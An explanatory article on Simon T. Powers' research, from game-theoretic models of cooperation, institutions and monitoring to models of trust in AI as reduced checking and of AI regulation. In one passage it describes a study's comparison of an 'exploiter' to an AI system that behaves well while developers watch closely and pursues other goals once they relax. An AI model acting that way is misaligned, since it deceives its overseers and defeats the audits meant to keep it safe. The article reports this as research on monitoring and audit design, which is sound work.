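# Simon T. Powers: from the evolution of cooperation to trust in AI and its regulation

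## Career, collaborators and the problem behind the work

Simon T. Powers is a computer scientist at the University of Stirling in Scotland who builds mathematical models and computer simulations of cooperation. Powers' main contributions are models of how cooperative groups form and how people come to make rules for themselves, and more recent work on when people should trust artificial intelligence (AI) and what regulation can achieve. Most of this work is co-authored. Its recurring subject is the social dilemma, a situation in which each individual gains by not cooperating, though all would do better if everyone cooperated.

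### From Southampton to Stirling

Powers began by studying a problem in evolutionary biology in a computer science department. In the doctoral thesis *Social Niche Construction* (2010), Powers argued that organisms can evolve traits that reshape the groups they live in, and that the benefits of cooperation favour such traits. Richard Watson supervised the thesis at the University of Southampton. Powers credits another researcher there, Alex Penn, with the initial suggestion that evolving traits could change how strongly natural selection acts between groups.

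Powers then held two research posts. The first, which his Edinburgh Napier University biography dates to 2011, was with Joanna Bryson in the computer science department at the University of Bath. The second, from 2011 to 2015, was with Laurent Lehmann in the Department of Ecology and Evolution at the University of Lausanne. Powers, Daniel Taylor and Bryson wrote *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations*. Earlier models in which punishment sustains cooperation had allowed only defectors, the individuals who do not cooperate, to be punished, but experiments had since shown that defectors punish cooperators too. With Lehmann, Powers turned to human institutions, such as the rules by which early farming groups might have shared irrigation water.

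Powers then became a lecturer at Edinburgh Napier, probably in 2015 or 2016. The university's biography has no starting date. Its repository lists a contract date of 3 June 2016 for Powers' article *How institutions shaped the last major evolutionary transition to large-scale human societies*. This suggests that Powers worked there by that summer, but the evidence is indirect because universities also file papers that staff wrote before they arrived. The first firm date is June 2019, when IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) listed Powers at Napier on its masthead.

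Powers moved from Napier to Stirling between March 2024 and November 2025. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) lists him at Napier on the earlier date, and *What's It Like to Trust an LLM* (Powers, Urquhart and colleagues, 2025) lists him at Stirling on the later one. His post is Lecturer in Trustworthy Computer Systems, a title Stirling also uses in its record of a July 2026 conference paper.

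The Napier biography also lists Powers as an associate editor of *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* and of the journal *Adaptive Behavior*. It is unclear whether either role is current. Powers was on the magazine's masthead in June 2023, but a new editor-in-chief, Ketra Schmitt, took over in January 2024. The two-part *Introducing the Editorial Board* (2024) then presented several people from the 2023 board, but not Powers. This is weak evidence of a departure, because the series may not have covered everyone. The undated biography is the only source for the *Adaptive Behavior* role.

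### The turn to AI

Powers does not seem to have published a first-person account of the move into AI, so the route has to be inferred from publications. The move was visible by 2018, when there was a workshop on trusting machines and Powers and a large group of colleagues wrote a magazine article on the same subject. Han, Perret and Powers (2021) then presented a model of trust in machines in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*. Regulation became a separate subject of the work in 2023.

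In his Napier biography, Powers described two interests in AI. One was using it to help a group avoid exhausting a shared resource, for example through smart energy management. The other was designing systems in which independent artificial agents cooperate, modelled on human institutions. The applications at that time were smart grids, community energy systems and cloud computing. His 2025 author note lists AI governance first and adds trust between people and artificial agents. Powers seems to have first studied AI as a tool for cooperation and a new kind of participant in it, and only later as something to trust or regulate. But the Napier biography is undated and may not have reflected the papers he was writing at the time.

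Peter Lewis, one of the 2018 co-authors, described a similar turn to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine. While on the faculty of Aston University in Birmingham, Lewis worked with companies and other organisations that were adopting AI, saw both good and bad effects on people, and "recentered" the research on trust and technology. There is no evidence that Powers's turn came about in the same way.

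### The main collaborators

The Anh Han, professor of computer science at Teesside University in England, has co-authored Powers' AI papers since the 2018 article. Han uses evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread or die out in a population when those that earn more are copied or reproduce more. Before working on regulation with Powers, Han modelled races between AI developers who can save time by skipping safety precautions.

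Cédric Perret has collaborated on both the older and newer parts of Powers' work. In *Playing the political game*, Powers, Perret and Thomas Currie studied the cost of negotiating rules, which should rise as a group grows and may push the group towards hierarchy. Perret also co-authored the 2021 model of trust in machines and is the first author of *Formalising Trust as Reduced Monitoring in Human-AI Interaction* (2026). Theodor Cimpeanu, a postdoctoral research fellow at Stirling, co-authored that paper and the 2024 one on regulation. Cimpeanu uses evolutionary game theory to study how institutions might prevent races to the bottom in AI, and is particularly interested in fairness.

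Lewis, Jeremy Pitt and Anikó Ekárt come from other parts of computer science. Lewis holds a Canada Research Chair in trustworthy AI at Ontario Tech University and directs its Trustworthy AI Lab. Lewis and Stephen Marsh developed a general model of how people decide whether to trust something. In 2025, Powers and others applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Pitt is professor of intelligent and self-organising systems at Imperial College London and was editor-in-chief of *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* until the end of 2023. Pitt uses computational logic to write formal models of social processes for systems that people and machines run together. Ekárt is professor of artificial intelligence at Aston University and works on evolutionary algorithms, which solve engineering problems by varying and selecting candidate solutions. Pitt and Ekárt co-wrote the 2025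 article with others.

These collaborations have produced two kinds of publication. The papers with Han, Perret and Cimpeanu are mostly formal models, whose results a reader can check against their assumptions. The magazine articles with the wider group are essays and should be judged on their arguments and examples.

### A dilemma in numbers

Suppose two farmers share an irrigation channel that needs clearing. A clear channel is worth 3 units to each of them, whoever does the work. Clearing it takes 4 units of effort, which they split if both work. If both work, each gets 3 − 2 = 1. If only one works, that farmer gets 3 − 4 = −1 and the other gets 3. If neither works, both get 0.

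| Payoff to the first farmer | Second farmer works | Second farmer stays home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First farmer works | 1 | −1 |
| First farmer stays home | 3 | 0 |

The first farmer does better by staying home whatever the second does, getting 3 instead of 1 if the second goes out, and 0 instead of −1 if the second stays home. The second farmer faces the same choice, so both stay home and get nothing, although each could have had 1. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known model of a social dilemma.

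The story is an illustration, but its payoffs follow a formula Powers uses in the thesis. If *b* is the benefit and *c* is the cost, two cooperators get *b* − *c*/2 each, a lone cooperator gets *b* − *c* while its partner gets *b*, and two defectors get 0. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when *b*/*c* is between 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the job is not worth doing even when two share it.

Above 1, the job is worth doing alone, and the situation becomes the Snowdrift game. If the benefit in the example rises to 5, a farmer whose neighbour stays home gets 1 for working and 0 for not working. If the neighbour works, staying home is still better, because the farmer gets 5 instead of 3. In a large population where farmers are paired at random, working and staying home give the same average payoff when a third of the farmers work. That payoff is about 1.67, compared with 3 if everyone worked, so some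 of the dilemma remains.

Perret and colleagues also use a third game, the Stag Hunt, in which a player has no reason to defect if their partner cooperates. The danger is that both defect because each fears the other will.

The examples in Powers' thesis come mainly from nature. Some bacteria release molecules that bind iron and help cells take it up. Making the molecules takes energy, but every bacterium nearby can use them, so a cell that makes none outcompetes its neighbours while the group as a whole grows less. Overuse of a shared resource is a similar problem. An organism that consumes quickly and wastefully gains an advantage over its neighbours but leaves less for all, including itself.

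Competition between AI developers can also take this form, but need not. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, divides such races into three cases according to how much speed a developer gains by skipping precautions and the risk of disaster. In the first, safe development is best for everyone and prevails without intervention. In the second, unsafe development is collectively better and also prevails. In the third, which lies between them, unsafe development spreads even though safe development would be better for everyone. Han sees a need for regulation only in this third case. Whether a particular race belongs there depends on its actual risks and rewards, which cannot be determined from a game-theoretic model alone.

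### How evolutionary game theory studies it

Classical game theory assumes that players work out their best move. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price adapted it to contests between animals, without requiring the animals to reason this way. In evolutionary game theory, each individual has a strategy, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common. The payoff represents reproductive success in models of bacteria, but in models of people it usually determines who gets imitated. Alalawi and colleagues assume that people copy others who are doing better, so they don't have to assume that people are fully rational or have complete information.

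What a strategy earns depends on how common the other strategies are. Take the first version of the farmers' game, imagine a very large population that pairs up at random, and let *x* be the share who cooperate. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability *x*, and so earns *x* × 1 + (1 − *x*) × (−1) = 2*x* − 1 on average. A defector earns 3*x*. The standard equation for the change in *x* over time, the replicator equation, is then

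d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*) × (cooperators' payoff − defectors' payoff) = −*x*(1 − *x*)(1 + *x*).

The right-hand side is negative for every mixed population, so cooperation declines from any starting point short of unanimity.

| Share cooperating | Average payoff of cooperators | Average payoff of defectors | Average of the whole population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.7 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
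| 10% | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0.19 |

Defectors are better off than cooperators in every row, but they also end up far poorer than they began. Selection in this model favours whoever is doing better at the moment, regardless of where the population is heading.

Real populations are finite, and chance matters in them. Alalawi and colleagues use a common rule for this case. An individual A compares payoffs with a randomly chosen individual B and adopts B's strategy with probability

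*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*f*_B − *f*_A))),

where *f*_A and *f*_B are the two payoffs and β is the strength of selection. With β at 0, imitation is a coin toss. With β at 1 and half the population cooperating, a cooperator who looks at a defector switches with probability 0.82, and a defector who looks at a cooperator switches with probability 0.18. Losing strategies can therefore spread now and then by luck.

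Imitation alone would eventually leave everyone with the same strategy, so the modellers add a small chance that an individual switches strategy at random. When such switches are rare, the population spends almost all its time in uniform states and occasionally jumps from one to another. A result of 80% cooperation means that, in the long run, the population spends about 80% of its time with everyone cooperating. It does not mean that four in five people are cooperating at any one moment, and it is not a forecast for a particular date.

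The poor result for the farmers depends on partners meeting at random and on payoffs being fixed. Cooperation can win if partners don't meet at random, because cooperators who mostly meet one another earn close to 1, while defectors left with other defectors earn close to 0. Biologists had known for decades that population structure, meaning who interacts with whom, could favour cooperation in this way. In his thesis, Powers objected that they usually took this structure as given and rarely asked how it had evolved.

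Rules change the second assumption. A fine of more than 2 units for staying home would make working the better choice whatever the neighbour does. But agreeing on the fine and collecting it takes time and effort, and each farmer would rather leave that to the other.

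## How cooperative groups and their rules evolve

Small groups are one kind of population structure that can favour cooperation. In the thesis, Powers asked why organisms would live in such groups. Many traits that shape groups are heritable. The distance a plant's seeds travel can evolve, and bacteria in a biofilm, a colony of cells stuck to a surface, may influence the colony's size by how much sticky material they secrete. Powers argued that such traits evolve together with cooperation, each favouring the other, and called this process social niche construction.

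### Why a preference for small groups can spread

Powers extends the farmers' game to groups by letting the members of each group meet at random. With a benefit of 0.9 and a cost of 1, a cooperator in a half-cooperative group earns 0.15 on average and a defector 0.45. In a fully cooperative group everyone earns 0.4, which is less than the defector's 0.45 but more than the half-cooperative group's average of 0.3.

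When there are several groups, those with higher average payoffs grow faster. In an example with two groups of ten, the number of successors each member leaves is one plus its payoff.

| | Cooperators at the start | Cooperators one generation later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First group | 9 of 10 (90%) | 12.15 of 13.96 (87%) |
| Second group | 1 of 10 (10%) | 0.95 of 10.76 (9%) |
| Both together | 10 of 20 (50%) | 13.10 of 24.72 (53%) |

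The share of cooperators falls within both groups but rises overall, because the first group grows more. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It requires groups that differ in their share of cooperators, and small groups formed at random differ more than large ones.

Suppose that some organisms inherit a preference for small groups and others for large ones, and that at first cooperators are equally common among both. Cooperation does better in small groups, so cooperators become more common there. Most of the organisms there prefer small groups, so the preference and cooperation come to occur together more often than by chance, which geneticists call linkage disequilibrium. Cooperation raises average payoffs, so organisms that prefer small groups now leave more offspring, and the preference spreads even though group size brings no advantage of its own. More organisms then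 live in small groups, which favours cooperation further.

The argument depends on two assumptions. First, organisms that prefer small groups must end up in smaller groups than others do, or they will not be the ones who benefit. Second, the smaller groups must favour cooperation more than the larger ones. If neither size supports any cooperation, the preference for small groups cannot become linked with cooperation.

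Powers concluded from this that any selection on group structure that comes from social behaviour must favour structures that support cooperation. But other pressures also act on group structure. If large groups are better at fending off predators, for example, that advantage may outweigh the selection for cooperation.

### The 2011 simulation

Powers, Penn and Watson (2011), in *The Concurrent Evolution of Cooperation and the Population Structures that Support it*, tested the argument on a simulated population of 1,000 organisms. Each organism inherited a behaviour, cooperative or selfish, and a preference for the number of founders in its group, from 1 to 40. At the start, every organism preferred 20 founders. Organisms with the same preference formed groups at random, reproduced in them for five generations and then dispersed into a common pool, from which new groups formed. This cycle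 ran 6,000 times. Between cycles, 1% of the population mutated, usually to prefer one founder more or fewer.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a benefit of 0.9 and a cost of 1, the population began without cooperators and ended with almost nothing but cooperators, while the average preferred founding size fell to about 1. At a founding size of 1, each group is made up of a single founder's descendants, so cooperators live only with other cooperators.

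The population reached small, cooperative groups only by chance. Preferences for group size drifted up and down with no clear direction until a preference for about five founders or fewer happened to arise and quickly took over. To see why, Powers and colleagues ran the simulation with group size fixed at different values. Above about six founders, making groups one founder smaller did not increase cooperation, so the second assumption failed. A population that started with groups much larger than 20 might therefore never reach the small cooperative ones, even though its members would be better off in them.

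The Snowdrift game, with the benefit raised to 1.1, also ended with groups of about 1, but the preferred size fell from the beginning. In this game a defector does worse than a cooperator when cooperators are rare, so some cooperators always survive. With groups of 20, about a sixth of the population cooperates. This share affects the variance between random groups, which is *P*(1 − *P*)/*z*, where *P* is the share of cooperators in the population and *z* is the founding size. With *P* at one sixth, halving the groups from 20 to 10 doubles the variance from 0.007 to 0.014. In the Prisoner's Dilemma *P* starts at zero, so halving the group size barely increases the variance.

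As a control, Powers and colleagues let organisms form groups by size preference as before, but drew the behaviours in each group from the whole population, so preferring small groups no longer brought an organism more cooperative neighbours. Group size did not evolve significantly and cooperation did not increase. Because the control removes only the link between size preference and cooperation, this is good evidence that the link causes the result in the model.

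Powers and colleagues also added a direct advantage for larger groups. Preferred group size still fell in the Snowdrift game but no longer fell in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the earlier decline had depended on drift. The Snowdrift case may be common in nature, and they cite yeast experiments that fit it. They suggest that this milder dilemma could first produce small groups, in which forms of cooperation that require greater individual sacrifice then evolve.

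The simulation makes linkage easy. The organisms reproduce asexually, so offspring inherit the two traits together, and nearly all organisms find a group of the size they prefer without losing fitness. Powers and colleagues expected a weaker effect where controlling group size reduces fitness, and they did not defend the specific numbers. They proposed a test with bacteria that share iron-binding molecules. If an experimenter supplies plenty of iron, cooperation no longer brings a benefit, and the clumps that start new colonies may grow larger over many cycles. If iron becomes scarce again, the clumps should shrink.

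### Choosing the rules

People can also change their situation by agreeing on rules, such as a fine for farmers who stay home. In Powers' models, which use the economist Leonid Hurwicz's definition, an institution is a set of possible rules for a group's interactions, from which its members choose the ones they will live under. The rules determine what each person may do and what they get from each combination of people's choices.

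Powers and Lehmann (2013), in *The co-evolution of social institutions, demography, and large-scale human cooperation*, modelled groups that could build something like an irrigation system. Cooperators contribute to a common good and defectors do not, but both help set the rules. A third type, the asocials, stay out and get neither the benefits nor the sanctions. The group invests a share *h* of the common good in the system and uses the rest to sanction defectors. Each member has a preferred *h*, and the group adopts the average.

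Everyone in the institution pays 0.1 for the negotiations. Each cooperator also pays a cost *C* of 0.1 and produces an amount *B* of 0.9. The sanctions fund falls on the defectors in equal parts, so with *n*_c cooperators and *n*_d defectors, cooperators hold out when

*C* < (1 − *h*) × *B* × *n*_c / *n*_d.

Take a group of ten cooperators and ten defectors. If it invests 85% of the common good, each defector loses 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135, which is more than the 0.1 saved by not contributing. If it invests 95%, each loses only 0.045 and defection pays. The more a group invests, the more cooperators it needs to begin with:

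| Share invested (*h*) | Cooperators needed to resist defectors |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 18% |
| 85% | 43% |
| 95% | 69% |
| 99% | 92% |

In a single mixed population, the institution does not last. Everyone lives under the same *h*, so preferring a particular value gives no one an advantage, and preferences drift at random. Eventually *h* comes close to 1, sanctions become too weak, and defectors take over. Asocials then replace the defectors, because defectors still spend resources negotiating over a common good that no longer exists.

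The outcome changed when Powers and Lehmann divided the population into 50 patches with migration between them. A patch that invests well can support more people and sends out more migrants, who take their preferences with them, while one that invests too much loses its cooperators, shrinks and sends out fewer. Preferences settled at an *h* of about 0.8 to 0.9, and cooperation remained stable. As in the 2011 model, differences between groups drive the change, but here they spread preferences about rules.

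The capacity of a patch, a measure of how many people it can support, rose about tenfold from 20. In the model it equals

20 + 300 × (1 − e^(−0.0075 × *h* × *n*_c × *B*)).

With *h* at 0.85, 20 cooperators raise the capacity to about 52. This makes room for more cooperators, who raise the capacity again, and it reaches 200 at 160 cooperators. In a second run with a higher ceiling, the number of people in the institution grew from 20 to 1,000. But groups had to start small. When migrants mixed completely across patches, cooperators could reliably get established only if the initial capacity was below 17.

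Powers and Lehmann also tried letting one leader set *h*, allowing negotiations to fail and making sanctions less efficient. Cooperative institutions still evolved under a wide range of settings. But other assumptions in the model make it easier for them to evolve. People inherit their preferences from their parents, and the model averages those preferences instead of simulating bargaining. Nobody has to catch defectors, because the fund is automatically converted into penalties. These penalties are split among the defectors, so each one loses more when there are fewer of them, to a degree that few real systems of enforcement match. At an *h* of 0.85, a lone defector among 19 cooperators would lose about 2.6, although a defector's growth rate before sanctions is only 1.9.

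The assumption that farming technology could greatly raise capacity has better support. Powers and Lehmann cite estimates that early irrigation farmers may have lived up to 250 times as densely as hunter-gatherers. They concluded that their explanation of how farming societies grew was logically sound, which is a weaker claim than saying the societies actually grew this way.

### From farming groups to states

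In *How institutions shaped the last major evolutionary transition to large-scale human societies*, Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann (2016) proposed that the ability to negotiate rules was a key driver of the move from small groups of kin and acquaintances to societies of strangers. They start from a result in game theory called the folk theorem. Cooperation can last among self-interested people if they expect to go on dealing with each other, care about future payoffs and know how others have behaved. Rules can help to create these conditions.

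Between 1200 and 1800, many villages in the Italian Alps required a majority vote before anyone could buy or sell rights to the common land. This tied families to the village and gave them a reason to care about its future. Medieval merchants, by contrast, often traded with people they might never meet again. Under a system called the Law Merchant, traders could pay to register a complaint against a cheat or to look up a partner's record. The judges could not enforce fines, but traders had reason to pay them because an unpaid fine damaged their reputation.

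Rules can also serve a few people at everyone else's expense. Present-day hunter-gatherers mostly settle rules in open discussion, and ancient graves suggest little inherited status before farming. Farming let some people store a surplus, and irrigation made it hard to leave the group. Leaders could then change the rules to favour themselves.

Rival explanations include conquest by elites and cultural group selection, in which people copy what is common in their group and more cooperative groups outcompete others. Powers and colleagues accepted that the explanations overlap. They objected to cultural group selection mainly because it portrays people as too passive, when people actually adjust how much they cooperate to the circumstances and argue about the rules. The objection is fair, but most of the historical evidence fits more than one account. *Cooperation in large scale human societies*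 (2021) restates the central claim that making their own rules allows self-interested people to keep cooperating as societies grow.

In *The institutional approach for modeling the evolution of human societies* (2018), Powers set out the theory behind this work more fully. Members of a group first play a political game, in which they negotiate the rules of an economic game, and then earn their payoffs in the economic game. Some researchers had defined institutions as the rules of the economic game, which leaves open where the rules come from. Others had defined them as stable patterns of behaviour, such as driving on one side of the road. Powers objected that models built on this second definition attribute change to chance and competition between groups, with no room for members who deliberately rewrite the rules.

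A model in the same article qualifies the 2013 result. Total capacity across all groups is fixed, so one group can grow only at the expense of others. Members evolve to invest nearly everything in the productive good, leaving no money for rewards and punishments, and cooperation collapses. Powers called this the "tragedy of the political game". It does not occur when investment raises a group's own capacity with diminishing returns, as in the irrigation model. Powers thought that returns must always diminish eventually and that the tragedy was therefore unlikely in many situations. Even so, the stability of the 2013 institutions depends partly on how returns change with investment. Members in the 2018 model also came to prefer rewards to punishments, although punishment costs less once most people cooperate, because cooperators benefit from rewards even when there is nobody to punish.

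### Who pays the monitors?

The 2013 model took for granted that someone would do the work of enforcement. Powers, Ekárt and Lewis (2018), in *Modelling enduring institutions*, asked when self-interested members would take it on. They started from the field studies of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who examined fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for up to a thousand years. Ostrom found eight principles behind institutions that last:

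1. Clear boundaries around the resource and the group entitled to use it.
2. Rules that suit local conditions.
3. A say for the users in changing the rules.
4. Monitors who are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Sanctions that depend on how serious the offence is.
6. Cheap and accessible ways to settle disputes.
7. Outside authorities that respect the users' right to organise.
8. For larger resources, several layers of organisation with small local groups at the base.

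In the irrigation systems Ostrom studied in Spain, monitors could keep a third of the fine from any defector they found. Villages in Japan hired patrols for their common land and let them demand money and saké from offenders.

Powers and colleagues compared two ways of paying for monitoring. In the first, each member decides whether to pay a separate tax for it. This fails whatever the parameter values, because someone who pays bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone. Nobody pays the tax, so there is no monitoring and nobody cooperates. In the second, the group decides together to set aside a share of the common pool, and this can work.

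Suppose that 100 members each contribute 2 units at a cost of 1. A monitor can check five people, each check costs 0.2, and the fine for not contributing is 4. Five monitors check 25 people, so a defector faces a one-in-four chance of the fine, an expected loss of 1. That just cancels the gain from defecting. The 25 checks cost 5 units out of a pool of 200, so the group must set aside slightly more than 2.5%. In general, the share must exceed

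(cost of one check × cost of contributing) / (amount contributed × fine).

Setting aside more than this minimum is wasteful once everyone cooperates, but getting everyone to cooperate is harder. Without cooperators the pool is empty, so there is no money for monitors, and without monitors nobody has a reason to cooperate. Some members must therefore monitor for free at first, and the group should start by setting aside a larger share and reduce it later. It may then be able to repay the volunteers. But evolutionary game theory cannot explain why anyone would volunteer, because it assumes that people respond only to current payoffs. Powers and colleagues therefore recommended combining it with agent-based models, which are simulations that specify how each individual reasons and acts.

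Jeremy Pitt and others had already coded six of Ostrom's principles into such simulations. The first three were enough to keep the institution going when the agents always obeyed the rules about how much to take, but the next three were also needed when some agents broke those rules.

This work was partly a preparation for socio-technical systems, whose behaviour depends on both people and technology. In a community energy scheme, for example, households might share the power they generate while software agents trade it for them. Such a scheme can suffer from the same free-riding as an irrigation channel, and monitoring it also uses resources, in this case computing time or energy. In *Co-creating Enduring Institutions for Socio-Technical Systems*, Powers, Ekárt and Lewis argued that Ostrom's principles would need to be formalised before designers could build them into systems with artificial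 members. They also thought that the models would need to include trust and fairness to make better predictions, but were unsure whether game theory could put a value on either.

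## What it means to trust a machine

Powers began to treat trust as a subject of its own in May 2018, when he, Cédric Perret, Neil Urquhart and Simon Wells held a three-day workshop at Edinburgh Napier called Trust in Intelligent Machines. *Trusting Intelligent Machines* (Andras, Esterle and colleagues, 2018) sets out the ideas that came from the workshop. The article has twelve authors, including Han, Lewis and Pitt, and its acknowledgements credit Powers with leading the project and the writing. A workshop called Trusting Intelligent Machines followed in Germany in 2019.

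Andras and colleagues distinguished three kinds of trust. Inductive trust comes from experience, as when a commuter trusts a driverless car that has behaved as expected every day. Social trust matters when a machine's goals may differ from the user's, so the user has to think strategically about what it will do. Moral trust rests on shared values that hold even when breaking them would be advantageous.

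A machine that nobody has used before has no record, so they thought early adopters would need an explanation of how it works. Explanations can also repair trust. If a satellite navigation system sends a driver along an unfamiliar road, the driver may stop relying on it unless it reports that an accident has blocked the usual one. Many people would base their trust on a friend who already uses the machine or on the company behind it. This saves effort but makes trust fragile. A shopper who learns that a website's review system is flawed may stop trusting every seller on the site.

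For moral trust, Andras and colleagues proposed rules for developers. A machine should identify itself as a machine and never give a false explanation of what it did, and developers should keep the code and data needed to repeat any decision. For social trust they turned to game theory, which suggests that people can trust a partner with its own goals if they deal with it repeatedly, know its reputation or can switch to a rival. The article has no model of its own, but Han, Perret and Powers soon modelled repeated dealings.

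### Trust as checking less

Economists often measure trust with the Trust Game. One player receives some money and may send part of it to a second player. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the second player returns as much or as little as they like. The amount sent counts as trust. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, objected that sending money is itself the cooperative act, so the game cannot show whether trust leads to cooperation. Psychological definitions of trust refer to beliefs and feelings that are hard to observe in a person and harder still in a language model.

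Powers and his co-authors instead define trust as reduced monitoring, which means checking a partner less often after seeing the partner cooperate. The idea goes back to the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who thought people use trust as a shortcut to avoid working out every way an interaction could go wrong.

Someone who regularly buys spare parts online cooperates with the seller by paying for them. Inspecting the first few parcels and then rarely checking later ones is trust. Whether the parts are genuine depends on the seller's trustworthiness. A buyer can cooperate without trust, by paying but inspecting every parcel, and can trust an untrustworthy seller if they stop inspecting parcels just as the seller starts to cheat. Stephen Marsh, a computer scientist who has studied trust for about thirty years, makes a similar distinction in *The Elephant in the Room*. People give trust, but trustworthiness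 belongs to whatever they are trusting, and they can trust something they know to be untrustworthy.

### The 2021 model

Han and colleagues had two players meet in a Prisoner's Dilemma for 50 rounds on average. In each round, both get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. A lone defector gets 2 and the partner loses 1. A player who wants to know what the partner did must pay 0.25 to check. The model allows five strategies:

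| Strategy | What the player does | When the player checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | Cooperates whatever happens | Never |
| Always defect | Defects whatever happens | Never |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies the partner's last move | Every round |
| Truster | Plays tit-for-tat until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber defections by three, then cooperates | Every round at first, then in 25% of rounds |
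| Exploiter | Cooperates until the partner trusts, then defects | Only until then |

A truster who catches the partner defecting goes back to tit-for-tat for good.

Over 50 rounds with a partner who always cooperates, a tit-for-tat player earns 50 and loses 12.5 to checks, which leaves 37.5. A truster also earns 50, but checks only in the first three rounds and then in a quarter of the remaining 47. That makes 14.75 checks on average, so the truster loses about 3.7 and keeps 46.3.

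Checking less often slows a truster's response to exploiters. A truster who checks a quarter of the time takes four rounds on average to catch an exploiter.

| Checks once trust has formed | Cost of checking a partner who always cooperates | Rounds lost to an exploiter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every round | 12.5 | 1 |
| 25% of rounds | 3.7 | 4 |
| 4% of rounds | 1.2 | 21 |

Compared with tit-for-tat, a strategy that checks a quarter of the time gains 8.8 with a cooperative partner and loses about 2 with an exploiter, so it does better unless roughly four in five or more partners are exploiters. If it checks only 4% of the time, that threshold falls to about two in five, because most of the gain comes from cutting checks to a quarter, while the losses keep growing as checks become rarer.

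When Han and colleagues let players copy successful strategies, trusters were the most common type as long as a check cost no more than about 0.3. When checks were free, tit-for-tat did about as well. When checks were expensive, most players always defected, but the population still cooperated more than one without trusters and exploiters.

Which strategy won also depended on the stakes. In interactions of about 20 rounds, with every payoff cut to a tenth, the benefit of cooperation was smaller than the payoff lost by checking, and defection won. With payoffs a thousand times larger, exploiters took over. Han and colleagues explain that the gain from betraying a trusting partner is then so large that reciprocity can hardly make up for it in so few rounds. Longer relationships widened the range of stakes in which trusters did well. This suggests that people would trust a chatbot with routine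 purchases before they trusted it with a deal worth millions. Trust could also do harm when checking reduced payoffs only slightly but trusters rarely did it. Exploiters then spread, and cooperation fell below the level that tit-for-tat alone would have sustained.

Han and colleagues expect people to rely on trust more with machines than with each other, because machines are harder to check. A shopper can count change at a till, but cannot easily tell whether a sales chatbot recommended a product because it suits them or because the shop earns more from it. The designers may even have hidden the reason. But the model supports this prediction only when checking takes a moderate amount of time or money. If it takes a great deal, players stop cooperating, which here would mean refusing to use the machine. The paper has no measurements of the time or money people spend checking machines, so it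 cannot show which outcome to expect.

### Honest mistakes and easier games

The 2021 model covered only the Prisoner's Dilemma, and its players never made mistakes. Perret and colleagues extended it to the Snowdrift game and the Stag Hunt and allowed for mistakes. They reported the same main findings at a conference in July 2026, in *Formalising Trust as Reduced Monitoring in Human-AI Interaction*.

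When players made no mistakes, trusters were common in all three games, but they increased cooperation mainly where the temptation to defect was high. They made little difference in the Stag Hunt, where tit-for-tat players got cooperation started and players who always cooperate then took over because they lost no payoff to checking. Trust can therefore be widespread without being the reason people cooperate. A measure that equates trust with cooperation would not show this.

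Mistakes change this result. If two tit-for-tat players each make the wrong move 2% of the time, they have only about a 13% chance of getting through 50 rounds without a mistake, and a single mistake can set off a long run of retaliation. A truster who checks a quarter of the time overlooks three out of four mistakes, and cooperation continues. With mistakes in the model, trust increased cooperation in the Stag Hunt as well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trust helped most when players made mistakes in 2–3% of moves. But mistakes also made trusters less common overall and favoured players who always defect.

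How much to check depends on the game. Cutting checks from 25% to 4% of rounds increased cooperation in the Snowdrift game and the Stag Hunt but reduced it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where exploiters have more to gain.

Perret and colleagues compare the exploiter to an AI system that behaves well while its developers watch closely and pursues other goals once they relax. They suggest that a version of the model with realistic costs could help in planning audits. The comparison is useful, but the present model is still far from ready for that purpose. Its exploiters know exactly when the partner begins to trust, and its trusters can neither learn how often to check nor regain trust once they lose it. The model also assumes that a check always reveals the truth, which is optimistic for audits of AI systems.

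### Users and developers

In these models, both players choose from the same strategies. People and AI companies are in different positions, so *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives them different roles. Users decide whether to adopt a system and how often to check it, while developers decide whether to make it safe. Powers is one of the paper's 24 authors and shares last authorship with Han and Alessandro Di Stefano.

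In the main example, a developer earns 4 each time a user adopts the system. Safety costs 0.5, and the penalty for an unsafe system is 0.1. If users adopt without ever checking, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 a round and a safe one 3.5. If users check every round, they stop using an unsafe system after the first of ten rounds, so its developer averages only 0.39 a round. Losing customers reduces the unsafe developer's earnings far more here than the penalty does. A penalty above 0.5 would make safety more profitable even if nobody checked.

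With the penalty at 0.1, developers switched to safe systems when the cost of checking was low. At a checking cost of 0.5, the population cycled: users stopped checking once systems were safe, developers took advantage, and users started checking again. At a cost of 1, users eventually stopped using the technology and developers made unsafe systems. Developers kept making safe systems at higher costs when Bashir and colleagues simulated users who learn by trial and error, because these users kept experimenting and some of them always checked.

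The mathematical analysis gives three stable outcomes: unsafe systems that nobody uses, unsafe systems that everybody uses, and safe systems that everybody uses. Universal use of unsafe systems can last only if they still benefit their users and the penalty for unsafe development is smaller than the cost of safety. Universal use of safe systems requires a penalty larger than that cost. Trusting strategies do not change which outcomes are stable, but they affect which one a population reaches. Bashir and colleagues conclude that governments should both punish unsafe development and make AI systems easy to check, for example through public audits.

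### Trusting a language model

In the 2025 essay *What's It Like to Trust an LLM*, Powers and colleagues begin by arguing that a language model is not just another pocket calculator. A calculator gives the same answer every time, carries no bias from training data and does only arithmetic. A language model can give different answers to the same question, covers almost any subject and uses phrases such as "let me think about it" that make it seem human. Pupils usually learn some arithmetic before they get a calculator, so they can tell when an answer looks wrong, but anyone can use a language model to write about a subject they know nothing about.

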